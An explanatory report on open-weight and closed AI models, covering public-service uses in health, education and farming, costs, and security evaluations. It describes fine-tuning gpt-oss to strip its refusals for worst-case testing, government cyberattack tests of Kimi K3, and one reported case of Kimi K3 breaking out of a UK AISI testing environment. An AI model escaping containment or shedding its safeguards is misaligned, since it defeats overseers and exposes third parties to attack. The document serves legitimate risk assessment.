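# Open-weight and closed AI models: whether governments can require companies to open them for the public good

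## What it means to open a model, and how a government can ask for it

Companies that develop large AI models offer them to the public in two main ways. Some keep the model on their own computers and sell access to it. Others publish the model as a set of files that anyone can download, run and change. Many governments want AI to help hospitals, schools and farmers who could never pay for a model of their own, so they ask companies for more openness. Some also want to restrict published models, since criminals and hostile states can download the same files.

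A company that publishes or withholds a model is mainly publishing or withholding its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous quantity of text to improve these predictions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs next to nothing, though, and anyone with a copy and a large enough computer can run the model without its developer.

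An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and others can use the model only through a service. Software usually connects to that service through an API (application programming interface), which lets it send requests to the model on the provider's computers.

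### What a hospital or ministry gains from the weights

An API is enough for much office work, and it is easier than running the model oneself because the provider buys the hardware and fixes the faults. But a hospital that holds the weights can do several things that an API does not allow.

An organization that has a model's weights can run the model offline. A model on local hardware keeps working when the cloud service or the connection to it fails (Brookings, *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, 2026). This helps a rural clinic with a poor connection, or a ministry that keeps some of its networks off the internet.

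A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can also keep its data in-house. An API request sends patients' notes to another company's computers, often in another country, and the hospital relies on that company's promises about how it stores and uses them. The OECD post *AI openness* names healthcare and national security as fields where organisations may consider data too sensitive to share with a third party.

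Fine-tuning, further training that adapts an existing model to a task, language or style, does not always require access to the weights. Some developers sell it through their API, but they choose which models customers may adapt, and customers must send them the training examples. A health ministry that has the weights can adapt the model to a minority language or to the format of its own medical notes without waiting for a developer to decide that the market is worth serving.

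A provider can retire a model, raise its price, leave a country or obey an order to cut customers off. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *Winning the AI race, losing the AI market* (2026) describes open-weight models as "harder to switch off from afar". A ministry with its own copy can keep using it, although nobody is obliged to improve it.

All of this depends on having enough hardware to run the model. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, from July 2026, reports that laptops due in autumn 2026, with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, can run models of roughly 120 billion weights. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. Even compressed to 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, so running it requires a server room and staff. A hospital without a server room can rent an open-weight model from a cloud company.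 It still has to send its data out of the building, but it can change hosts and keep the same model.

Whoever downloads a model's weights also takes on responsibility for its safety. Developers use training, filters and monitoring to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. In a closed service the developer runs the filters and watches for abuse, but a downloaded copy is only sure to keep the safeguards that were trained in, and even those are fragile. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken them. A hospital that adapts a model should therefore test its safety again, and it has to install any later corrections itself.

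### Degrees of openness

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels, from a model that no outsider can use at all to one that comes with its data and code and no restrictions. A shorter version, which also separates open-weight models by their licences, looks like this:

| Degree of openness | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Send requests to the model on the provider's computers | Anthropic's Claude |
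| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, which stays on the provider's computers | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | Download, run and change the model within limits that the developer sets | Meta's Llama 4 |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Download, run, change and share the model with few legal conditions | Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling |
| Open-source AI | Also study how the developer made the model, and build an equivalent | Allen Institute for AI's OLMo |

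An American company released Inkling in July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that permits commercial use and modification. Meta attached its own conditions to Llama 4, so Bengio and colleagues do not count the Llama models as open source. Such conditions bind users who fear a lawsuit but do little to stop others. For example, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models, although the licence explicitly forbade it.

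Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. Its best-known definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that also maintains the definition of open-source software. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms usable in practice, the developer has to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

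*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to publish their training data. In its notes to the definition, the Open Source Initiative argues that training data is not equivalent to a program's source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the data. For example, a developer that trained a model on patient records could meet the standard by describing the records in full, without publishing them.

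Few of the models that companies advertise as open source go this far. One exception is OLMo, from an American non-profit institute that publishes weights, data and code together. The Open Source Initiative calls it "openwashing" when a company uses the label for a system whose licence contains restrictions. Governments do not agree on the terms either. The meaning of open-weight and open-source AI "remains contested", according to a G7 text that the G7 Research Group reproduces, and the EU has its own legal definition. A minister who calls for "open" AI may therefore mean anything from a downloadable file with conditions attached to a system that a university could rebuild.

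### Why a release is final, and how to judge its risk

The largest step on the scale is from an API to a download. A provider that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can correct it for every user at once, block an account or shut the service down. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do any of this to copies that people have already downloaded. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can delete the files, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers. But a determined user can still find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted.

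Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any later date but cannot close an open one. A law that forces a company to publish its model's weights therefore differs from most laws, because repealing it does not undo the release.

A release isn't necessarily dangerous just because it can't be undone. Much depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If an attacker could get the same help from a closed service or a search engine, the marginal risk of publishing is close to zero. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) recorded a high-level consensus that this was the right way to assess openness.

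*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out an early procedure for the assessment. The assessor first specifies the threat (who would do what, with which model), establishes how large the risk is without open models, and examines existing defences. Only then does the assessor gather evidence on the marginal risk (what the release would add), ask how hard it would be to defend against, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to the research then available on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other threats, and found too little evidence to tell how large the marginal risk was. The procedure has held up better than that finding, which dates from March 2024, when models were far weaker, and is little guide to the risk of a release today.

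The marginal test can allow small increases in risk to add up. Suppose a government accepts any release that raises the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack by no more than one percentage point over what is already available. Ten releases in a row could each add one point and pass, because each becomes part of the baseline for the next, but together they would raise the chance by ten points. Bengio and colleagues warn of this accumulation, and the OECD post calls it the "boiling frog" effect. Adding a limit on total risk would address the problem in principle, but estimating total risk is even harder than estimating the increase from one release.

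Governments should make the same comparison for benefits more often than they do. The benefit to a hospital of publishing a model is what the hospital can do with the weights beyond what it could do with a decent API contract.

### Publishing, licensing and cheap access

"Opening a model for the public good" can mean three different arrangements, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

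The most far-reaching option is to publish the weights. Hospitals with the necessary hardware then get everything described above, and so does everyone else, including the developer's competitors. Nobody can undo the release. The developer also loses trade secret protection for the weights, because the law protects valuable information as a trade secret only while its holder keeps it confidential.

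A company can instead license the model to the state. The government gets the right to use the model, perhaps with a copy of the weights for its own computers, and promises to keep them confidential. Depending on the terms, public hospitals could run and fine-tune the model on government servers, while the developer keeps its trade secret and the general public gets no copy. The main weakness is that the weights could be stolen, which would carry much the same risks as publishing them. Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that even AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and a health ministry would probably do no better.

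Finally, a company can give public services cheap or free access to a model through its API without releasing the weights. The company doesn't have to disclose anything, and it can continue to monitor use and correct faults. This may well be the quickest way to give doctors a good model. But a hospital using the API has to send data outside its own systems, and the arrangement lasts only as long as the contract and the discount.

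### The means a government has

A government could simply use the open-weight models that already exist. It has a reason to ask for more because the strongest models are mostly closed, although Bengio and colleagues put their lead at less than a year. The ways of asking run, roughly, from those that leave a company free to refuse to those that leave it no choice:

1. An appeal. Ministers or a group of states call on companies to open their models. Refusal costs a company nothing except perhaps some goodwill.
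2. Lighter regulation. The law imposes fewer duties, for instance less reporting, on developers who publish their weights. This rewards openness but works only if the duties are burdensome enough for relief from them to matter.
3. Building its own model. The state pays for a model and publishes it. No company has to agree, but the state needs money, staff and compute (the processing power for training and running models), and it opens only what it has managed to build.
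4. A funding condition. A developer accepts a duty, such as publishing weights, in return for public money or compute. The duty is binding, on those who apply for the funds.
5. A legal privilege in exchange for release. The state offers an exemption from a general law to companies that open a model. It can be worth more to a large company than any grant, and the public bears the cost of whatever the general law was there to prevent.
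6. An order to serve or license. The state obliges a company to supply a particular user, or issues a compulsory licence, which is permission to use protected technology without the owner's consent, normally for a fee. The weights need not become public.
7. Compelled publication. A legal duty obliges the company to release the weights to everyone. It is the only means on the list that destroys a trade secret against the owner's will, so the owner is likely to go to court or demand compensation.

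This ranking is imperfect. A government that builds its own model puts no pressure on any company, and this option ranks above lighter regulation only because the outcome no longer depends on a company's decision. A condition attached to large funding may also achieve more than a legal order that the government is afraid to enforce.

Three questions apply to any attempt by a state to open a model, whichever of these means it uses. The first is whether the state had the power to do so. It needs both legal authority and practical leverage over the company, since an order has little effect on a developer that has no staff, assets or important customers in the country. The second is what the state obtained (weights, a licence or a discount), on what terms, and whether the company would have done the same without being asked. The third is whether the people the state meant to serve benefited.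 Showing this requires evidence that patients, pupils or farmers were better off than they would have been with the services already on sale, which download figures do not provide.

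## Health, education and farming: whether the benefit depends on having the weights

Appeals for shared AI, such as India's at its 2026 summit, rest on the assumption that patients, pupils and farmers benefit more when a public service can obtain a model's weights. Field evidence supports this for weather forecasting and, in part, for protein research. But the main trials in clinics and schools used closed models over an ordinary internet connection, and having the weights would probably have added little.

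### Where users needed the weights

In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent weekly forecasts of the start of the monsoon by text message to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The date matters because a farmer who sows after the first rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows. The India Meteorological Department already forecast the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the southern tip of the country, several weeks ahead, but that date is a poor guide to when the rains will start elsewhere.

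Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) produced the forecasts by combining two AI weather models with a statistical one, as they describe in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. Google's NeuralGCM adds neural networks to equations from atmospheric physics, while AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, learns entirely from data. The statistical model uses 124 years of Indian rain-gauge records to estimate the chance that the rains will begin in each of the next four weeks, given that they have not begun yet. For an area around 18° north, the historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. The chance rises to 42% once the model takes into account that they have not started yet.

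A regression fitted to past seasons then combined the three sets of predictions into one probability for each week. It can rely heavily on the AI models for the coming week and less for the fourth. It also discounts a predicted wet spell at times of year when early rain is often a false start.

One measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which squares the gap between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the rains began that week, 0 if they did not), so lower is better. For 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast scored 5–10% better than the historical dates. In 2025 it scored about 20% better, partly because the historical dates predicted the rains unusually poorly that year. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks.

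A farmer already knows whether the rains have started, so it is fairer to compare the combined forecast with the statistical model alone. In 2000–2024 the combined forecast beat that model by about 15% one week ahead, and a smaller advantage remained up to four weeks ahead. Aitken and colleagues concluded that forecasts from the AI models alone were not good enough to send to farmers beyond the first week. A good part of the combined forecast's accuracy came from India's own rain records.

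The weights mattered most before the forecasts went out, when researchers had to decide which models to trust. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models. Each place has only one monsoon onset a year, and most of the models were trained on weather data from 1979 to about 2018, which left roughly six onsets for a fair test. With the weights, the researchers could also run the models on weather from 1965–1978, before the training period, and check the results against Indian records. They could not do this for FuXi-S2S, because its developers had released only a limited set of its forecasts. It had three years of usable test data, and it did well on some measures and badly on others, possibly by chance. Even with the extra years, the sample was too small for a definitive ranking.

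The provider of a closed model could have run it on the past years if the researchers had asked, but they would have needed every developer to agree, and to agree again for each new version. Both developers had already published their weights, so India did not need the power to compel either of them.

It is less clear what the farmers gained. The 2025 results cover only the accuracy of the forecasts, and the evidence that farmers act on such forecasts comes from earlier randomised experiments. Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are a better test of a forecast than the size of the harvest, because a cautious farmer may buy drought-tolerant seed, see no drought, harvest less than the neighbours and still have decided well. This seems right, but somebody has to record the decisions. Some farmers also got the forecast too late to use. The ministry sent messages for 28 areas, each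 two degrees of latitude by two of longitude, and in seven of them the rains had begun before the first message.

AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules. *Nature* published the paper describing it in May 2024 without the code, and scientists could use the model only through a web server. More than 1,000 of them signed a protest letter, according to *AlphaFold 3 Angst* in the biotechnology magazine GEN. The article quotes the computational biologist Stephanie Wankowicz on the paper's claims: "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them." In the letter, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), the signers complained that the paper came without even a runnable program.

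DeepMind first defended the AlphaFold 3 server as a way to balance research access with its commercial interests, since Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs. The journal's editor-in-chief appeared to suggest a different reason, biosecurity, according to the ASBMB opinion piece *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. DeepMind soon changed its mind and promised a release within six months. The developers released the code and weights for academic use on 11 November 2024, according to Isomorphic Labs' page about the model.

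Anyone could download that release's code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, and only on request (Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, quoting *Nature*). AlphaFold 3 is therefore not an open-weight model in the usual sense. The terms restrict both the weights and the model's predictions to non-commercial work by or for non-commercial organisations, such as universities and government bodies (The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*). A government laboratory could use the model to study a neglected disease, but a local manufacturer could not use its predictions to develop a medicine for sale.

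Several companies had by then built open-source tools based on AlphaFold 3, according to Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024), a summary of *Nature*'s news report. A government that wants such a tool for its drug industry would do better to look at those tools and their licences than to press DeepMind. The protest came from scientists, who had leverage because DeepMind wanted them to believe its results.

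### Where an API was enough

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, mostly in low- and middle-income districts. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officers' notes to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o at several points in a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must open and acknowledge a red alert but may then ignore the advice.

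Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool's introduction in 15 clinics. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and the analysis covered 39,849 visits. Physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved the tool, and by their ratings, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda also telephoned patients after eight days. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

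OpenAI paid for the study and selected the physicians, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. When two physicians rated the same visit, they disagreed a good deal about what counted as an error. But the result was promising enough to justify a stricter test.

That test was a randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and involved 103 clinical officers. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, received emergency care, had a missed diagnosis or died. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

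The unadjusted rate of treatment failure was slightly higher in the group with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the data fit a modest benefit or none. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

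The tool did improve the records. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had the tool. The result for treatment plans was similar. But the tool made no clear difference to how well clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or to how they treated high blood pressure.

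Little in either study depended on who held the weights. Penda put its instructions and Kenyan guidelines into the prompt and did not fine-tune the model, so it could swap GPT-4o for another model fairly easily. It chose GPT-4o because it answered quickly and learned well from a few examples. OpenAI also supplied computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Penda would have had to find both elsewhere if it had used a downloaded model.

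A trial in Nigerian schools also used a closed model. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, as an English tutor in a six-week after-school programme for first-year senior secondary students at public schools in Edo State. They assigned students at random. Their World Bank working paper, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, reports that the programme raised scores on a test of English, knowledge of AI and digital skills by 0.31 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). The gain in English, the main outcome, was 0.23 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

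Newspapers preferred a more striking figure. Jaiyeola, in *AI seen reducing students' two-year work to six weeks*, reports that 12 sessions produced learning gains equal to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. Such conversions divide the gain by what students normally learn in a year, so a modest gain looks large where schools teach very little. The figure also doesn't show whether the gain would last for two years, or even until the next term.

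Teachers in the Nigerian trial opened each session with a suggested prompt, offered more while students worked, and led a short discussion at the end, according to ICTworks, a site about technology in international development. The result is therefore evidence for a supervised programme, and a ministry that handed out chatbot accounts without the teachers could not count on the same result. Nobody in the trial used an open-weight tutor, so there is no evidence from it on whether one would have worked as well.

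### Open and closed models on the same questions

Researchers have compared open and closed models directly on medical questions from Rwanda and Kenya. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions about typical patients, which 101 Rwandan community health workers recorded in Kinyarwanda. Local doctors and nurses answered the same questions. Expert evaluators scored the answers to about 500 of the questions from 1 to 5 on each of eleven criteria.

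The closed models did better in English. Google's Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53, compared with 4.16 for the open-weight DeepSeek R1 and 3.99 for Meditron-70B, an open model for medicine. Meditron's answers to questions in Kinyarwanda were unusable. The other models scored only 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda than in English, and still scored higher than the doctors and nurses, whose answers were much shorter.

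A model that anyone could adapt, and that its developers had already adapted to medicine, failed completely in the language that the health workers in Rwanda spoke. General models did well in it, though nobody had tuned them for Rwanda. The right to fine-tune a model for a small language is useful only if somebody has the data, money and skill to do it.

Open models did better in the Kenyan comparison. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* (Mwaniki and colleagues, 2025) tested three closed models (GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two open-weight ones (DeepSeek R1 and Google's MedGemma) on 507 written cases. OpenAI's o3 had the highest scores on most criteria, but the models' uncertainty ranges broadly overlapped, and all five beat the clinicians on most criteria.

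Neither comparison involved real patients, and the Penda trial gives reason for caution about relying on written answers. Developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones, so the scores don't show how large the gap is today. A health ministry choosing between an open and a closed model should repeat the exercise with current models, in the language its staff use.

### What self-hosting would cost

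Penda's figures allow a rough comparison between paying for an API and running an open-weight model on a rented machine. In the randomised trial, GPT-4o cost an average of $0.04 per patient. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, according to Korom and colleagues, so the tool would cost about $16,000 a year in model fees. The same $16,000 would cover one machine running day and night, or 8,760 hours a year, only if the rent were no more than $1.83 an hour, and at that price nothing would be left for staff.

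A larger health service might do better. Suppose that:

- the API costs $0.04 per visit at any volume;
- a machine that can run a suitable open-weight model rents for $3 an hour and copes with two million visits a year;
- the service rents one spare machine in case another fails;
- it employs one engineer for $30,000 a year.

The API price comes from the 2025 trial. The rent, capacity and salary are illustrative assumptions, and anyone using the calculation should replace them with local quotes.

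| Visits a year | API | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | $16,000 | $83,000 (2 machines) |
| 2 million | $80,000 | $83,000 (2 machines) |
| 10 million | $400,000 | $188,000 (6 machines) |

On these assumptions, self-hosting becomes cheaper at about 2.7 million visits a year, nearly seven times Penda's volume. If the API price halved, the threshold would rise to roughly ten million visits. A ministry that already has suitable machines and staff would break even at a much lower volume.

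A small service can also rent an open-weight model from a cloud company and pay per request, so it doesn't pay for idle machines. In the Kenyan comparison, all five models, open and closed, cost between $0.008 and $0.017 per case. At those prices, a service should choose a model by the quality of its answers.

Language also affects the cost. Models split text into tokens (pieces of words), and providers charge by the token. Rutunda and colleagues found that answers averaged 1,173 tokens in Kinyarwanda and 905 in English, and that the Kinyarwanda answers cost about a quarter more. Running the model on one's own machine does not remove this disadvantage, because the extra tokens still take computing time.

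Model fees are a small part of what a clinic spends. Patients in the Penda trial's control group spent an average of $3.85 on antibiotics alone. With the tool, spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower, which is more than the $0.04 spent on the model. However, Agweyu and colleagues caution that the saving may not cover the tool's other costs.

According to The Borgen Project, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that they would jointly invest $50 million in AI tools for 1,000 clinics, starting in Rwanda. That is an average of $50,000 per clinic. At Penda's rates, an average clinic, with about 25,000 visits a year, would spend about $1,000 a year on the model. A price cut by the developer would therefore hardly change what such a programme can afford.

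### When a public service should insist on the weights

A clinic with a reliable internet connection, a widely spoken language and a few hundred thousand visits a year can use an API, especially at a discount. It should avoid building its software around one provider, and Penda's design shows this is feasible.

A clinic without a dependable internet connection needs a model that runs on its own hardware. The Penda and Nigerian trials do not show how well such a model would work, because both relied on an online service. A model small enough for a clinic's laptop would probably be weaker than the best closed models, so a ministry should run a trial before assuming similar results.

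Protecting confidential records is a weaker reason for needing the weights than it first appears, at least for ordinary notes. Penda removed names, contact details and identity numbers before sending notes to the model. In the 2025 study, its staff still found possible identifiers in about five of every 10,000 notes. That rate may be acceptable for notes about a cough or a sprained ankle. Removing identifiers works less well for genetic data, which can identify a person without a name, or where the law forbids sending health records abroad. In those cases a hospital needs a copy of the weights, though a confidential licence would work as well as publication.

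Health services have a stronger case than most other users for continued access to the same version of a model, because trial results apply to a particular version. Penda's randomised trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. If the provider withdraws that version, or the provider's government cuts off access, a hospital without the weights has to move to a model that nobody has tested in its clinics.

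Users sometimes need the weights to find out whether a model works, as the monsoon project and AlphaFold 3 show. People discuss this reason less often. A ministry can learn a great deal about a language model by sending it questions through an API. A weather model is harder to test this way, because the tester has to run the same version over decades of past weather. When a wrong answer would reach millions of people at once, a government has good reason to make this kind of testing a condition of buying the model.

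### What limits the benefit besides the model

At Penda, staff had to learn to act on the tool's advice. In the first month, clinicians left serious alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, whether or not they could see them. Penda then coached its staff, told each clinician how they compared with colleagues, and praised those who used the tool well. The rate among clinicians who could see the alerts fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards. Engineers also had to speed up the software because its answers were arriving too late to be useful.

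Agweyu and colleagues used no such incentives in the randomised trial. Their panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice in full in 195 cases, and the panel thought their choice to follow or ignore it was justified in 284. A stronger model could produce fewer bad alerts, but it would not by itself make clinicians better at telling good alerts from bad ones. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a separate study of African primary care, also found that clinicians took up harmful and beneficial suggestions at different rates.

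Local data can be cheap compared with the models. In Rwanda the researchers paid nurses about $0.48 to check each question and linguists $1.13 to review each one. At those rates, checking all 7,143 submitted questions and reviewing the 5,609 good ones cost less than $10,000, not counting training, clinicians' answers and smartphones for the health workers. Governments could pay for many such collections, which would help them test closed models and fine-tune open ones.

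Once a system is in use, checking its answers costs far more than generating them. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, and a review cost a tenth of what the study's evaluators received, Rutunda and colleagues estimate that human checks would cost over $13 million a year. The model's fees for the same questions, at $0.0044 each, would be less than $70,000.

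Governments should also compare AI with simpler tools. In 2019–2020 Penda added ordinary decision trees to its electronic records, with reminders for some common conditions, and ran other quality programmes at the same time. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. The reminders covered far fewer conditions than AI Consult does, but clinics can use them without a model's weights or an API.

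## The security cost: OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi K3

How much publishing a model harms security depends on its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the tools attackers already have. OpenAI examined this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 and concluded that the model added little. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, is far more capable, and British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

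### OpenAI's worst-case test

gpt-oss is a pair of open-weight language models, the larger of which has about 120 billion weights. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by checking how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the version the developer releases, which an attacker can change. The researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore played the attacker. They trained versions of the larger model to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology or in hacking, and then tested those versions.

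OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers an attacker who has technical expertise and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, a threshold in its own safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that threshold when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

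OpenAI answered no to both. In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model the company had rated below High, on one internal test and did worse on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped, and no version completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

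The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model in biology, but by small margins. On the SecureBio tests it led DeepSeek R1 by 3–5 points. Without the extra training or web browsing, gpt-oss scored at or near the level of another open model on most tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the open rivals the same extra training as gpt-oss. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous beside them than it was, so the finding that it added little danger beyond theirs is fairly reliable. The finding that it stayed below High is less reliable because, as the researchers acknowledge, the training sets were small and the software around the model was simple. A determined attacker might have got more out of it. The test also covered only the methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when people have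 better ones.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, criticises tests of this kind more generally. He cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Zhang also argues that developers too often fail to specify the attacker they have in mind. OpenAI did specify its attacker's skills and budget, but most of its biology tests used harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter. Its paper also reports no trial in which people attempted the work with and without the model. Such a trial would measure more directly how much the model helps.

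### Kimi K3: stronger, with few safeguards

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than twenty times as many as the larger gpt-oss model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot still kept the weights private. They published their results on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July.

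ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking and scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

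The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, once someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

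News reports concentrated on the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain the gap. The comparison is misleading for an attacker choosing a tool, because the institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, and the public cannot buy them in that state. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

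The assessment did not delay the release. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot published the weights and a technical report. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as evidence that the United States was still ahead. That may be true, but it has little bearing on whether the release was safe. Ding and Anderson, journalists who cover Chinese technology, report that in a later test Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI testing environment but did not try to break into other organisations' websites.

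China's government, which had the most leverage over Moonshot, moved towards restriction in October 2026 with draft export controls. By November, Ding and Anderson report, Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody could make the same change to the copies of Kimi K3 already in circulation.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. It put the average lag behind closed models at four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright. The true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and companies do not always release their best closed models.

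A model's hacking ability matters more for security than its score on the general index. In July 2026 UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Z.AI's GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but on longer simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate for Z.AI's next model.

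| Estimate | What it compares | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

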